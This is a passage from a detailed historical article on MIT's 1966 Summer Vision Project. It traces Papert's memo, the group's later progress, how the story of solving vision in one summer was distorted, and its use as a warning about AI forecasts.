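# The 1966 MIT Summer Vision Project and its use as a warning about AI forecasts

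## What the 1966 memo asked for

The Summer Vision Project was a 1966 research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on computer vision, which means getting a computer to work out from a picture what is in front of the camera. Most people now know the project through a story that Marvin Minsky or Seymour Papert, two senior members of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Group, gave students one summer to solve computer vision. Writers on AI often use the story as a warning that experts in the field underestimate hard problems. For example, *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) described Papert as planning "to solve most open problems in computer vision within 1966 Summer".

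Papert set out the plan in a short memo dated 7 July 1966, Vision Memo No. 100 of the Artificial Intelligence Group. It lists the goals, gives a rough timetable for July and August, and divides the programming among eleven named people.

### The group and its equipment

The group belonged to Project MAC, a computing programme that MIT set up in the spring of 1963 with money from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The initials stood for both Machine-Aided Cognition and Multiple-Access Computer. Much of the programme aimed to let many people use one large computer at once, but the Artificial Intelligence Group had a different aim. Minsky explained in Project MAC's progress report for the year to July 1966 that the group wanted a machine that could take a fairly simple command and then find, grasp and assemble the parts of a simple mechanical device without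 human help.

For the project, the group had an industrial arm, a gripping hand and a PDP-6, a computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The PDP-6 had about 16,000 words of memory, and the group expected another 262,144 that summer. By July the system could already locate a cube on a table by sight and touch and pick it up with the arm.

The machine had two kinds of camera. One was an ordinary television camera, with an adapter that let a simple program place a digitised image of a chosen size in the computer's memory. Minsky's *Television Camera-To-Computer Adapter* described the adapter as newly completed. The other camera was the vidisector, short for image-dissector camera, and Papert based his plan on it.

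A vidisector measures the light at one small spot at a time, and the computer chooses the spot. *The Image Dissector 'eyes'* (Horn, 1969) explains how the group's cameras did this. A coating at one end of a vacuum tube turns incoming light into electrons, and a magnetic field focuses them into an image on a plate with a tiny hole in it. Only electrons from one small part of the image pass through the hole, and the tube then multiplies them into a measurable current. Changing the magnetic fields slides the image across the plate, so a different part falls on the hole. A program could therefore sample a scene coarsely and then look more closely at the parts that mattered. Each reading took time, and in Horn's account dark spots took longest because the camera needed to collect enough electrons for a reliable reading.

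### What machines could already see

In 1966, work on recognising solid objects was about three years old. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, Roberts (1963) described a program that reduced a photograph of flat-sided solids to a line drawing and then looked for stored shapes that could have produced those lines. The program could stretch, turn and join these shapes to make them fit. It determined an object's distance from the camera by assuming that the object was standing on the ground.

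Adolfo Guzman, a research assistant in the group, had a newer program called POLYBRICK, which he wrote up in May 1966, according to the MIT A.I. Laboratory's *Bibliography* (1970). POLYBRICK found bricks, or strictly parallelepipeds (solids with three pairs of parallel faces), in a drawing, even where one brick partly hid another. But it had no connection to a camera. Guzman-Arenas (1967) explained in his master's thesis, *Some Aspects of Pattern Recognition by Computer*, that a person first turned the picture by hand into a list of corners, giving each corner's coordinates and the names of its neighbors. A single brick seen at an angle became seven lettered points. The lists contained no errors, and the pictures were drawn without perspective.

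Even with such clean input, the program had trouble with unfamiliar shapes. It would report two "cubes" inside a hexagonal prism. Guzman-Arenas said the program was "not very successful in a foreign environment".

The group had a program that could reason about shapes once somebody had described them, and some rudimentary programs for describing flat-sided objects from camera images. Papert's plan was mainly about producing descriptions from images, and it added curved objects, colour and texture.

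### The goals and the timetable

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) wanted to use the group's summer workers effectively to build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose this task partly because it could be divided so that people worked independently and still contributed to something "complex enough to be a real landmark" in pattern recognition.

Papert set three general goals. The primary one was *figure-ground analysis*, in which a set of programs would divide a vidisector picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", meaning whatever the programs could not sort. He noted that this was impossible without a good deal of analysis of shapes and surfaces, so in practice it could not be separated from the second goal, *region description*. The final goal was *object identification*, in which the system would name objects by matching them with a vocabulary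 of known objects.

The memo's timetable called for programs that could, in July, analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap. Each face would have a uniform colour or texture distinct from the others, though a brick could have matching faces, and the background would be plain. For August, Papert gave first priority to objects of the same general shapes with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette pack with writing and coloured bands, or a cylindrical battery. The programs would then move on to "objects like tools, cups, etc."

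Seymour Papert fixed the project's basic structure only for a first phase, which would last until "some point in July", and invited everyone to help discuss the second. He planned to get a simple version running as soon as possible and then elaborate on it.

### Ten parts and one cylinder

Papert split the system into ten parts, (a) to (j), and put names against each.

| Part | Job | People |
|---|---|---|
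| (a) Quality functions | Measure colour, texture and other surface properties | Speciner, with Gosper |
| (b) Quality distribution analysis | Select the measures that suit the scene | Simpson |
| (c) Preliminary region proposal | Find connected areas with "constant" surface properties | Sussman |
| (d) Symbolic picture model | Keep account of the areas searched and the regions found | Lamport |
| (e) File of property lists | Store a description of each region | Sussman, Lamport |
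| (f) Principal boundary | Trace the outer edge of each region in order | Sussman, consulting Greenblatt and Gosper |
| (g) Curve properties | Test whether a run of points is straight, convex, smooth and so on | White, Geffner, Simpson |
| (h) Curve segmentation | Cut the outline into segments and describe them | White, Geffner, Simpson |
| (i) Global surface properties | Detect shading, highlights and gradual changes of texture | Benjamin, Speciner |
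| (j) Object identification and high-level executive | Match regions with known objects | Henneman, Guzman, Sussman |

Papert considered it original that the design started from surfaces rather than from lines or contours. The usual alternative was a line follower, which searches for an abrupt change in brightness and then tracks it. Guzman-Arenas pointed out that line followers do fairly well where neighbouring surfaces differ sharply. A program that simply groups points of equal brightness has trouble because lighting is rarely even. If two lamps shine on a flat rectangle, the area above a given brightness may look nothing like a rectangle.

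A cylinder shows how the parts were supposed to fit together. Papert used one as an example, though he described only its faces. Suppose it has a red top and a blue side and stands on a plain table, and the camera looks down on it at an angle.

The vidisector first reads three light intensities at each point through colour filters. The functions in part (a) combine these, for instance by taking the ratio of one intensity to another. Ratios are useful because a shadow changes the brightness of a surface much more than its colour. Part (b) then picks the functions that separate this scene well, and part (c) uses them to collect connected points with roughly the same value. If this works, it finds one red region and one blue one. Part (d) keeps calling (c) until it has accounted for the picture.

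Papert specified that each region's property list should, at this stage, include its surface quality, size, boundary length, boundary points, enclosing rectangle, moments (numbers that summarise how its area is spread out), and neighbouring regions. If a red region touched a blue one, for example, its list would include the blue region as a neighbour.

Part (f) goes back to each enclosing rectangle at a finer resolution and produces the points of the outer boundary in order. Once the points are in order, parts (g) and (h) can describe the outline as a series of curves. Papert gave the results he expected for a cylinder:

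- Face 1, the round end, is convex and smooth.
- Face 2, the curved side, has four segments: a line, a smooth convex curve, another line and a smooth concave curve. The two lines are parallel to each other, and so are the two curves.

The concave curve is where the round end cuts into the visible outline of the side. These descriptions also go into the property lists.

For the last step, matching, Papert proposed a list of rules, each consisting of a pattern and an action. The system would compare the pattern with a region's property list, and the action could then change the list, although it usually would not. The pattern for "cylinder" would be a description like the one above. For complicated actions, Papert planned to use CONVERT, a programming language for rewriting lists and other expressions by pattern, which Guzman had already used for POLYBRICK. He wanted this arrangement because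 it made new rules easy to add. He did not explain how a rule would combine two separate faces into one object, but the record of touching regions is the obvious place to start.

Much could go wrong before that last step. Light falls unevenly on a curved surface, and Guzman-Arenas warned that a program that looks for constant brightness, or even a constant rate of change in brightness, may report the side of a cylinder as two regions. The outline would then no longer fit the pattern. Part (i), which was to deal with shading and highlights, could in principle have caught the mistake, but Papert's entry for it is only a few words long.

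### Who was to do the work

The eleven people included research staff as well as students. Seven of them appear in Project MAC's printed list of personnel up to 1 July 1966, six days before the date on the memo. Leslie Lamport, Bill Gosper and William Henneman were on the research staff. Richard Greenblatt appears as a technical assistant in the project-wide list and as a member of the research staff in the Artificial Intelligence Group's own list. Guzman and S. Geffner were research assistants. Gerald Sussman is the only one of the seven listed as an undergraduate.

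The other four, Michael Speciner, John White, Simpson and Benjamin, are not on the list. They may have been summer workers who arrived too late to be included, and some or all of them may have been students, but their absence doesn't prove either.

Sussman had the largest role on paper. The memo lists him under four of the ten parts, and he coordinated the project's meetings. *50 years of computer vision*, a mailing-list post from July 2016, says the group put an undergraduate in charge to bring in fresh eyes and shake things up a bit. Its writer had heard this from Minsky in a class, so the account is secondhand and was written half a century later. The memo does support the part about Sussman's position.

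For some of the others it was an ordinary programming job. Lamport, who later became famous for his work on distributed computing, wrote up his share that October in *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966). His programs start from a square array of numbers that describes a scene. In a later note, he recalled doing Lisp programming for a vision project that summer but had no memory of the document, which he judged to be "of no technical interest".

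### How ambitious the plan was

The July scenes left out much of what makes vision difficult. No object hid another, the background was blank, and each face had a single colour or texture. Guzman's program POLYBRICK could already handle bricks that partly hid each other, so the July scenes were easier in that respect. The new difficulty was getting the descriptions from a camera instead of having a person prepare them by hand.

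The objects planned for August were harder. A cigarette pack violates the assumption behind part (c), that a face is an area of constant surface properties. Guzman-Arenas described the problem the following winter. Given a box with small letters on its sides, a program tends to find many small regions, which it then has to recognise as unimportant and use to reconstruct the face from their positions. Cups raise a different problem, because the gap inside the handle is a hole in the outline, and Papert had put off inner boundaries to "later versions" of part (f).

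Papert allowed 55 days for all this, 24 from the date of the memo to the end of July and 31 in August. Minsky had a similar timescale in mind and expected a first vision system to be running that autumn.

Papert listed the August goals as extensions in order of priority, and the second phase of his plan was still open for discussion. The system only had to name objects from a stored vocabulary, and he didn't say how large that vocabulary should be, how many scenes the programs had to get right, or how often. He hoped to reach the last goal on the list by the end of August. A system that could pick out one particular cup on a table would arguably have met it, but even that would have gone well beyond the flat-sided solids of Roberts's thesis.

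## What the group expected and how long it took

Papert set goals for July and August 1966 but did not forecast when machines would be able to see. Minsky came closer to a forecast that year, when he described the group's plans for its robot. He expected a "first-generation system for seeing" to be running in the autumn. He called the problem difficult "in an engineering sense rather than a theoretical one", and thought analysing real three-dimensional scenes would occupy most of the group's attention "for an indefinite period".

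### What Minsky meant

Minsky could hold all three views at once because the autumn system was a much smaller job than analyzing real scenes. He planned to build it by combining programs the group already had. Some read selected parts of a camera picture, looked for pieces of flat-sided objects and worked out where those pieces were in the room. If these programs could produce the clean drawings that Guzman's POLYBRICK needed, the group would have a machine that could see bricks.

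The group had already combined separate programs and devices with some success. In one demonstration, the robot's hand intercepted a thrown ball while a program tracked it through the television camera. The visual part was simple because the ball stood out and the program did not have to analyse its shape. For the next demonstration, Minsky wanted the robot to build a given structure from various objects piled on a table. He wrote that this would be the first demonstration to need a truly complex visual system, and he gave no date for it.

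Minsky called the problem an engineering difficulty, meaning that it was intricate but not baffling. He thought earlier attempts at pattern recognition had failed because each had tested one special technique on a problem that needed a large system. Building such a system can still take a very long time, so this claim is consistent with his "indefinite period", but it held up worst of his three statements.

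### The memos after the summer

The group wrote up its work in short numbered memos, which the MIT A.I. Laboratory later listed by date. The *Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Series Complete Listing*, from the laboratory's successor, CSAIL, has abstracts for most of them.

The closest match to Papert's plan came in September 1966. *Figure Boundary Description Routings for the PDP-6sVision Project* (White, 1966) described several programs that turned the vidisector's output into descriptions of the boundaries around objects. They fitted a straight line or a conic curve, such as part of an ellipse, to each stretch of boundary points and produced a list of segments for every boundary they found. This was roughly what Papert had wanted from parts (f) to (h), two of which he had assigned to White. The method suited the curved objects in the July scenes as well as the bricks, because the round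 end of a cylinder looks like an ellipse when viewed at an angle.

These are the main vision memos from the first fifteen months:

| Date | Memo | Content |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | Sussman and Guzman, *A Quick Look at Some of Our Programs* | Programs by the summer group |
| August 1966 | Greenblatt and Holloway, SIDES 21 | Finds the lines that form the sides of a solid or a flat figure |
| August 1966 | White, additions to the vision library | Changes to LAP, an assembler that the programmers used with Lisp |
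| September 1966 | White, boundary programs | Describe outlines as lines and curves |
| October 1966 | Lamport, *Summer Vision Programs* | Programs that start from a square array describing a scene |
| November 1966 | Krakauer, CNTOUR | Plots light intensity from the vidisector, for aiming and focusing it |
| January 1967 | Guzman, figure recogniser | Finds objects that resemble stored models |
| February 1967 | Minsky, Vision Memo | Proposes basic programs for handling picture data |
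| April 1967 | Griffith, POLYSEG | Turns a closed line of points into a polygon |
| June 1967 | Bowring, PSEG | Stores each region's outline, holes, neighbours and corners |
| September 1967 | Guzman, scene decomposition | Separates solids, including partly hidden ones |

The summer workers produced working pieces of the system, but none of the abstracts reports a test of them running together on one of the July scenes.

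Guzman's recogniser of January 1967 came closest to identifying objects. Given a set of models and a scene, which could include curved objects, it picked out every object that resembled one of the models, whatever its position, size or orientation. But a person had to enter the scene in symbols without errors, every object had to be in full view, and most objects needed more than one model.

In February 1967, Minsky was still proposing rules for basic matters, such as what should happen when a program requests a point outside the picture. He wanted comments immediately because "we should start on it at once". By June, Bowring's program stored region descriptions much like the property lists in Papert's plan. It had an entry for holes, which Papert had put off, but none for colour or texture.

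### The robot in 1967 and 1968

In the spring of 1967 the robot could stack identical blocks, and according to Minsky that was all it could do. *Intelligent robots* (Maguire and Arnold, 1967), a report for the trade magazine Electronics, described how its program detected the blocks by looking for lines in the picture. When the program found an intersection, it recorded it and searched for another line, until it had put together a whole shape. This was close to the line-following method that Papert had hoped to replace.

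Minsky's group was still programming the replacement. It would start with a coarse scan that used simple statistics, local combinations of colours, and textures, and then find the boundaries. This was very similar to the first three parts of the plan Papert had written ten months earlier. The equipment was late too. Minsky was only then adding the large memory he had expected in the summer of 1966, and he was waiting for a better camera. He wanted the robot's next task to be building a house-like structure with an arched roof from curved blocks of different sizes.

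Papert had intended the system to match objects with stored descriptions, but Minsky now told Maguire and Arnold that it would never do this, because matching would be "disastrous" when one object partly hid another. He wanted the machine to form a hypothesis from small clues, look for evidence, and try another hypothesis if the first failed.

A year later, Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968) described a robot system, demonstrated that spring, that could recognise blocks of various sizes and shapes and locate them on a table. It could build the tallest possible tower from the blocks it had, or sort them by size into separate stacks. Work on colour and texture was still under way. Minsky had become more careful about forecasts by then, and said "We do not like to predict how far artificial intelligence can be carried" with the ideas and techniques of the day.

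### Partly hidden objects

The group made faster progress on problems that did not involve a camera. Guzman's program SEE took a description of the lines, corners and regions in a picture and identified which regions were faces of the same solid. It did not need a stored description of a cube or a pyramid to do this.

SEE looked at the places where lines meet. Minsky and Papert explained its basic rules in Project MAC's report for the year to July 1968:

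- At a Y junction, three faces meet around a point. SEE counts this as evidence that all three belong to one solid, and links each pair.
- At an arrow junction, one line runs between two others. SEE links the two faces on either side of the middle line.
- At a T junction, one line stops against another, usually because one object is in front of another. SEE counts this as evidence against linking the face beyond the crossbar to either of the faces beside the stem. It draws no conclusion about whether those two faces belong together.

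When three faces of a single cube are visible, the near corner forms a Y, which gives one link between each pair of faces. Each of the three inner edges ends in an arrow at the outline, and each arrow adds a link between the two faces that share that edge. Every pair of faces therefore has two links, so SEE groups the three faces as one body.

When a scene contained several objects, the rules sometimes produced false links, for example where the corners of two cubes happened to line up. To handle this, SEE first grouped the faces with the strongest links, then let these groups compete for the remaining faces. A single false link was usually too weak to join two cubes.

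Papert's plan for July covered only objects that did not overlap, and SEE went beyond it by handling objects that did. But a person or another program still had to supply the lines, and the group found that step hardest.

### Why it took longer

Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969) covered some work up to February 1970. They wrote that, with very few exceptions, past attempts to analyse scenes by computer had been "rather fruitless". Most had cleaned up the picture, strengthened its features, extracted edges and corners, grouped these into objects, and then identified the objects. Mistakes accumulated from stage to stage, so the final result was chaotic even if each stage was quite good.

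Papert's 1966 plan had much the same order, although it allowed some returns to earlier steps, such as a second, finer scan of each region's boundary. Minsky and Papert now thought a program needed to go back far more often. Whether a faint line is an edge may depend on what the object is, but a program that works strictly from the bottom up has to find the edges before it identifies the object.

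Arnold Griffith's measurements of three dull white cubes on a dark background illustrate the difficulty of finding an object's edges. A scan across the picture easily picked up the outer edges, but it also picked up highlights, a crack between two cubes, the reflection of one cube in the top of another, the edges of shadows, and a spot of dirt. Edges between faces of the same colour often gave only a weak signal, and a coarse scan could miss them. Papert had allowed bricks with faces of the same colour in the July scenes, so even the easiest part of his plan had this problem.

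Griffith had a working program that partly remedied this. It found some of the edges, predicted where the missing ones should be (parallel to one already found, for example), and then checked those places. Checking for a line in a given position takes much less computation than searching the whole picture for every possible line.

By February 1970 at the latest, the group had a complete chain of programs from the camera through SEE to a new program by Patrick Winston. Winston's program could recognise wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks, and it could learn what made a structure an arch from examples and near misses. It worked by comparing descriptions, so the group had returned to something like the matching that Minsky had ruled out in 1967. However, finding edges was "still a problem", and Minsky and Papert thought none of the group's five or so methods for describing a boundary was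 theoretically firm. White had worked on the same task in the summer of 1966. Minsky and Papert also called the wider problem of flexible vision "incompletely understood", which is hard to reconcile with Minsky's earlier view that the difficulty was not theoretical.

Researchers at Stanford University had a similar delay but explained it differently. In a funding proposal from about 1970, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project admitted that its work on computers that interact with the physical world (a hand-eye robot, a computer-driven cart and speech recognition) had gone more slowly than expected. It attributed the delay partly to needing a computer that could serve many users and also respond to equipment in real time, which proved harder, slower and more expensive to set up than expected. It also said that building up a group of good computer scientists whose main interest was vision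 had taken a long time.

Neither reason is that vision was harder than it looked. Both may well be true, and equipment also delayed the work at MIT, where computer memory arrived late. But in a funding proposal, a laboratory would rather report problems it has nearly solved, and Stanford described both of these as largely resolved. Its main hand-eye task for 1971 was to build "castles" from simple blocks with flat faces.

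### The goals and the dates

In June 1973, the group still planned to work on natural objects. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (Minsky and Papert, 1973) lists, as one of its sub-goals, extending the work from flat-sided blocks to objects with curves, highlights, colours, stripes and shadows. Until then, the group's main vision system could handle only solids with uniform flat faces. Researchers call this kind of test setting, a small collection of simple solids usually on a plain background, a *blocks world*.

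The table compares Papert's goals with the earliest dates that these documents give for them.

| Goal | Planned for | Earliest date on record |
|---|---|---|
| Find bricks on a plain background | July 1966 | One cube before the memo; several identical blocks by May 1967 |
| Describe the outlines of objects | July 1966 | September 1966 |
| Describe surfaces by colour and texture | July 1966 | None; colour was still a planned addition in June 1973 |
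| Analyse balls and cylinders | July 1966 | None for the main system by June 1973 |
| Name simple flat-sided solids | Summer 1966 | February 1970 at the latest |
| Handle complicated surfaces and backgrounds | August 1966 | None by June 1973 |
| Identify tools, cups and similar objects | August 1966 | None by June 1973 |

Some separate programs got further with curved objects. By February 1970 Berthold Horn had one that could work out a sphere's shape from its shading, if the sphere had a uniform colour and the light came from a compact source. Lawrence Krakauer was developing another for scenes such as a bowl of fruit. Neither amounted to a system that could sort balls from bricks and cylinders and name them.

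It is harder to say how late Minsky's autumn system was, because he did not define it precisely. If stacking identical blocks was enough, the robot was at most about half a year late. Minsky and Papert even dated the first tower-building programs to 1965–1966 in their later proposal. That is hard to reconcile with what Minsky wrote in 1966, when he listed only ball catching and cube handling as finished and building as one of the next steps. If the system also had to connect the camera to Guzman's work on drawings, as Minsky had described, the first clear record of a complete chain dates from more than three years after autumn 1966.

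The group underestimated how long the work would take, and by more for Papert's goals than for Minsky's. Papert never promised to finish his August list, but he hoped to reach cups and tools by the end of that month. Almost seven years later, the group's main system could not handle a striped box.

The group continued to make fairly short estimates. In the 1973 proposal, Minsky and Papert declined to give dates for their milestones but said they would be surprised if any took as much as three years. The milestones included a machine that could find and replace a faulty part on an unfamiliar circuit board when told to in ordinary English, and a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee.

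Computers became good at naming the objects in ordinary, cluttered photographs only in the 2010s. The main test was ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each one. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the best error rate from about 26 percent to about 15 percent, and by 2015 the best programs made fewer errors than a trained person who took the same test. The contest was a much broader task than Papert's, with far more kinds of object and no control over the lighting or background. By 2026, general-purpose AI models could also describe a photograph and answer questions about it in ordinary language.

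## How the memo became a plan to solve vision in a summer

The popular story seems to have reached print in 1993, in a history of AI by Daniel Crevier. Margaret Boden repeated it in *Mind as Machine* (2006), her history of cognitive science, and Richard Szeliski took it from Boden for his textbook on computer vision. Later versions enlarged the task and turned an assignment to a student into a prediction that the student would succeed.

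### The version in the books

Szeliski's *Computer Vision* (2011) quotes Boden's account, in which Minsky asked his undergraduate student Gerald Sussman to spend the summer of 1966 connecting a camera to a computer and "getting the computer to describe what it saw". In a footnote, Szeliski adds that Boden cites Crevier as the original source, that Papert wrote the actual memo, and that the project involved "a whole cohort of students".

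The sentence from Boden describes an assignment, but not how far Minsky expected Sussman to get. A supervisor can set a student a task like this hoping only for a good start. Szeliski added the moral himself, using the story to illustrate a belief among some early AI researchers that the "visual input" problem would be an easy step towards harder problems such as reasoning and planning. He then remarked that the problem had turned out to be "slightly more difficult than that".

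His footnote is right about Papert but only partly right about the workers. It replaces one student with a group of students, although at least three of the eleven people in the memo were research staff. Szeliski's second edition (2022) repeats the story and the footnote word for word. A correction has been in print since 2011, but in a footnote, while the main text still names Minsky and Sussman.

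It is less clear where Crevier got the story. He was an engineering professor and AI entrepreneur who interviewed Minsky and Patrick Winston, among others, for his book *AI*, and Publishers Weekly noted in its review that he cited Minsky's observations. Either man could have told him about Sussman's summer, so the story may have come from Minsky himself, whom it now makes look foolish.

Nilsson's (2009) general history of AI also covered the project itself, in a section under its real name, among other early work on recognising solid objects.

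### From an assignment to a prediction

The best-known version is probably in the hover text of *Tasks*, a 2014 xkcd web comic by Randall Munroe about how hard it is to tell easy programming jobs from nearly impossible ones. Munroe wrote that Minsky gave "a couple of undergrads" the summer to write a program that could "identify objects in a scene" through a camera, and "figured they'd have the problem solved by the end of the summer."

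Szeliski's version had no such deadline. Munroe also changed the number of students from one to two. But his description of the task is closer to the memo than Boden's is, because Papert's final goal was naming objects.

On 13 July 2016, six days after the memo's fiftieth anniversary, Chris Sweeney wrote about the memo to the mailing list of the Four Eyes Lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Sweeney was amazed that "they" had thought object recognition simple enough to be an undergraduate summer project. Matthew Turk replied with a correction half an hour later, in the post titled *50 years of computer vision*.

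Sweeney linked to the memo and recommended reading it. Jayatilaka did the same in 2023, in the blog post where he wrote that Papert planned to solve most of the open problems in the field. Both men still described something much larger or simpler than Papert's plan, so easy access to the memo has evidently not been enough to correct the story.

More recent versions mix old and new details. LearnOpenCV (2025), a programming tutorial site, correctly named Papert but said he gave his students the task from Boden's sentence, which was to attach a camera to a computer and teach it to describe things. Later that year, *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025), a survey of object detection research, again named Minsky and said he set out to solve visual perception in a single summer project.

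| Version | Who set the task, and for whom | Task | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papert's memo, 1966 | Papert, for eleven named staff and students | A significant part of a visual system | Graded goals for July and August |
| Boden, 2006, citing Crevier, 1993 | Minsky, for Sussman | Connect a camera and have the computer describe what it saw | None in the sentence Szeliski quotes |
| xkcd, 2014 | Minsky, for two or so undergraduates | Identify objects in a scene | Solved by the end of the summer |
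| Sweeney, 2016 | "They", for undergraduates | Recognise objects in an image | Simple enough for a summer project |
| Jayatilaka, 2023 | Papert | Most open problems in computer vision | Solved within the summer |
| LearnOpenCV, January 2025 | Papert, for his students | Attach a camera and teach the computer to describe things | A seemingly straightforward project |
| Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, August 2025 | Minsky | Visual perception | Solved in one summer project |

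The story also appears in teaching materials. Course notes titled *computer vision* mention "the venerable summer project assigned by Minsky at MIT" in a sketch of how the field began. The undated course page *overly optimistic ai claims* lists the project among failed predictions. According to its 1966 entry, Minsky assigned computer vision to one undergraduate and expected a solution to the fundamental problems of object recognition within the summer.

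The same page quotes a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders of AI research, that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. It doesn't quote Minsky, and gives only an assignment and an expectation that somebody else attributed to him. Munroe didn't quote him either.

### How the changes compare with the memo

The change of author is the easiest to check, because MIT's repository lists Papert as the memo's sole author. Crediting Minsky is an understandable mistake, since the project was part of the robot work he described in the group's progress report, and he may well have helped decide who did what.

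The undergraduates matter more, because much of the joke depends on assuming that experts would give students a problem for the summer only if they thought it was easy. Papert chose the project partly because it was easy to divide, and research staff took some of the parts alongside the undergraduates. He also hoped it would produce a landmark in pattern recognition, which suggests he didn't consider it trivial.

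Turk's correction was mainly about scope. He pointed to the word "a" in Papert's opening sentence, which gave the aim as *a* significant part of *a* visual system. He took the memo to be about one early project, not object recognition in general, let alone all of computer vision. This reading is fair, and it rules out the versions by Jayatilaka and by Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, but it can make the plan sound more modest than it was. Papert wanted to move on in August to "objects like tools, cups, etc.", and that "etc." has no obvious limit. Munroe's phrase about identifying objects in a scene reasonably summarizes where Papert hoped to end up, if one adds that the system would choose from a vocabulary of known objects.

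Exaggerating the project's scope also distorts its outcome. Munroe wrote in 2014 that "we're still working on it", and Jayatilaka wrote in 2023 that nobody had completed the plan after 57 summers. If the plan was to solve computer vision, any unsolved problem in the field counts as a failure of the 1966 project. Papert's actual list ended with cups and tools, and by 2023 computers had been naming such objects in ordinary photographs for years. The group fell far short of his August goals, but it produced working pieces of the system.

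### Minsky's reported denial

Turk had another reason for doubting the story. He wrote that he was in a class where Minsky said the group were "not so naïve". Turk then described what the memo covered and why the group had put Sussman in charge, but it isn't clear how much of this came from Minsky and how much was Turk's reading of the memo.

The remark is weak evidence about 1966. Turk was recalling a class he had once attended, and Minsky had his own reputation to protect when he spoke to it. Minsky had died that January, so nobody could ask him what he meant. The remark may be better evidence of how old the story is. Turk finished his doctorate at MIT in 1991, and if he heard Minsky there as a student, people were probably telling some version of the story before Crevier's book came out.

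Minsky also disowned a much more famous forecast, with better evidence on his side. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines a 1970 Life magazine article in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied the quotation when it appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong.

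Muehlhauser still did not simply accept Minsky's later account of his views. In the 1990s, Minsky recalled having shared the view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this was from 1981. In 1967, Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That bold forecast is a reason not to assume he was generally cautious.

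The denial about the vision project has no witness like Raphael and no rebuttal from the time. The best support for it is Minsky's own 1966 report, which he wrote before there was any story to deny. He set no end date for the work on real scenes, which suggests he did not expect an undergraduate to finish the job by September. He did expect a first working system that autumn, though, so he was more naïve about the next few months than about vision as a whole.

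### Did Minsky give Sussman the job in person?

The memo is not enough to establish what Minsky said to Sussman. Minsky may have asked Sussman to spend the summer on the camera before Papert wrote anything down, and Papert may then have turned the idea into a plan for a whole group. This would explain why the story involves a named student, and why Papert made that same student coordinator of the project's meetings. Turk's explanation that the group wanted fresh eyes also fits, since it implies that somebody senior picked Sussman on purpose.

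In Boden's sentence, half of Sussman's job is to connect the camera, but the group had already done that by the date of the memo. Either Minsky gave him the assignment earlier in the year, or somebody later simplified the story, perhaps because "connect a camera and describe what it sees" is easier to remember than Papert's ten parts.

Szeliski, Munroe, Sweeney and Turk cite no account from Sussman, the obvious person to ask, and none from Papert beyond the memo. Even a first-hand account might not settle the question after so long. Leslie Lamport had forgotten his own report by the time Microsoft posted his note on *Summer Vision Programs* in December 2016.

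Much of the story is true. MIT had a summer vision project in 1966, with an undergraduate in a leading role. Its final goal was for a computer with a camera to name everyday objects, and Papert hoped to reach that goal by the end of August. It is plausible but unconfirmed that Minsky privately gave Sussman an assignment. The least supported claim is that Minsky or Papert expected students to solve computer vision that summer. Papert's plan was much narrower, and what Minsky wrote at the time suggests he did not expect this.

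## What the story can show about AI timelines

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most kinds of intellectual work as well as a person. The 1966 project seems to be a good reason to distrust short timelines, because Papert planned for two months and the field needed decades. As an argument, this has four premises:

1. Experts expected to solve vision quickly.
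2. It took decades.
3. They were wrong for a reason that applies to AI research in general.
4. The same cause distorts today's forecasts, so short AI timelines deserve a discount.

The first two premises still hold, in a weaker form, once the popular story is corrected. Papert hoped to progress to objects such as cups and tools by the end of August, though he never planned to solve vision. Computers became good at naming such objects in ordinary photographs only in the 2010s, so the error is still very large. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third and fourth premises.

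### Who makes the argument

Several writers who retell the story stop after the second premise. Chris Sweeney, in *50 years of computer vision*, and Jayatilaka used the story to show how hard vision is, and neither mentioned forecasts of future AI.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has made most of the argument, but in two separate works. Her 2019 book tells the vision story. According to a study guide, SuperSummary's *Artificial Intelligence*, she writes that Minsky, Papert and others assumed a working vision system would suit a graduate student project. Her 2021 paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive show "our own biases and lack of understanding of the nature of intelligence". It cites Moravec's paradox and old forecasts by Simon, Minsky and others, but not the 1966 project.

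Other sceptics cite different cases. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) suspected that human-level AI "will take hundreds of years". He compared it with nuclear fusion and with gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Brooks as saying he put dates on his predictions to "inject some reality into what I saw as irrational exuberance". Silva, in *We Have Been Here Before*, draws a similar warning from expert systems, fusion and virtual reality.

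Muehlhauser had encountered a general version of the fourth premise, that AI has a history of hype, so "today's projections are likely to be over-optimistic". He reviewed past forecasts to test it, and he didn't use the vision project either. So the project mostly illustrates an argument that people support with other evidence. Whether it could also support the argument depends on why the group was wrong.

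### Moravec's paradox

One possible cause is that people misjudge which tasks are hard. Mitchell quotes the best-known statement of this problem, from roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

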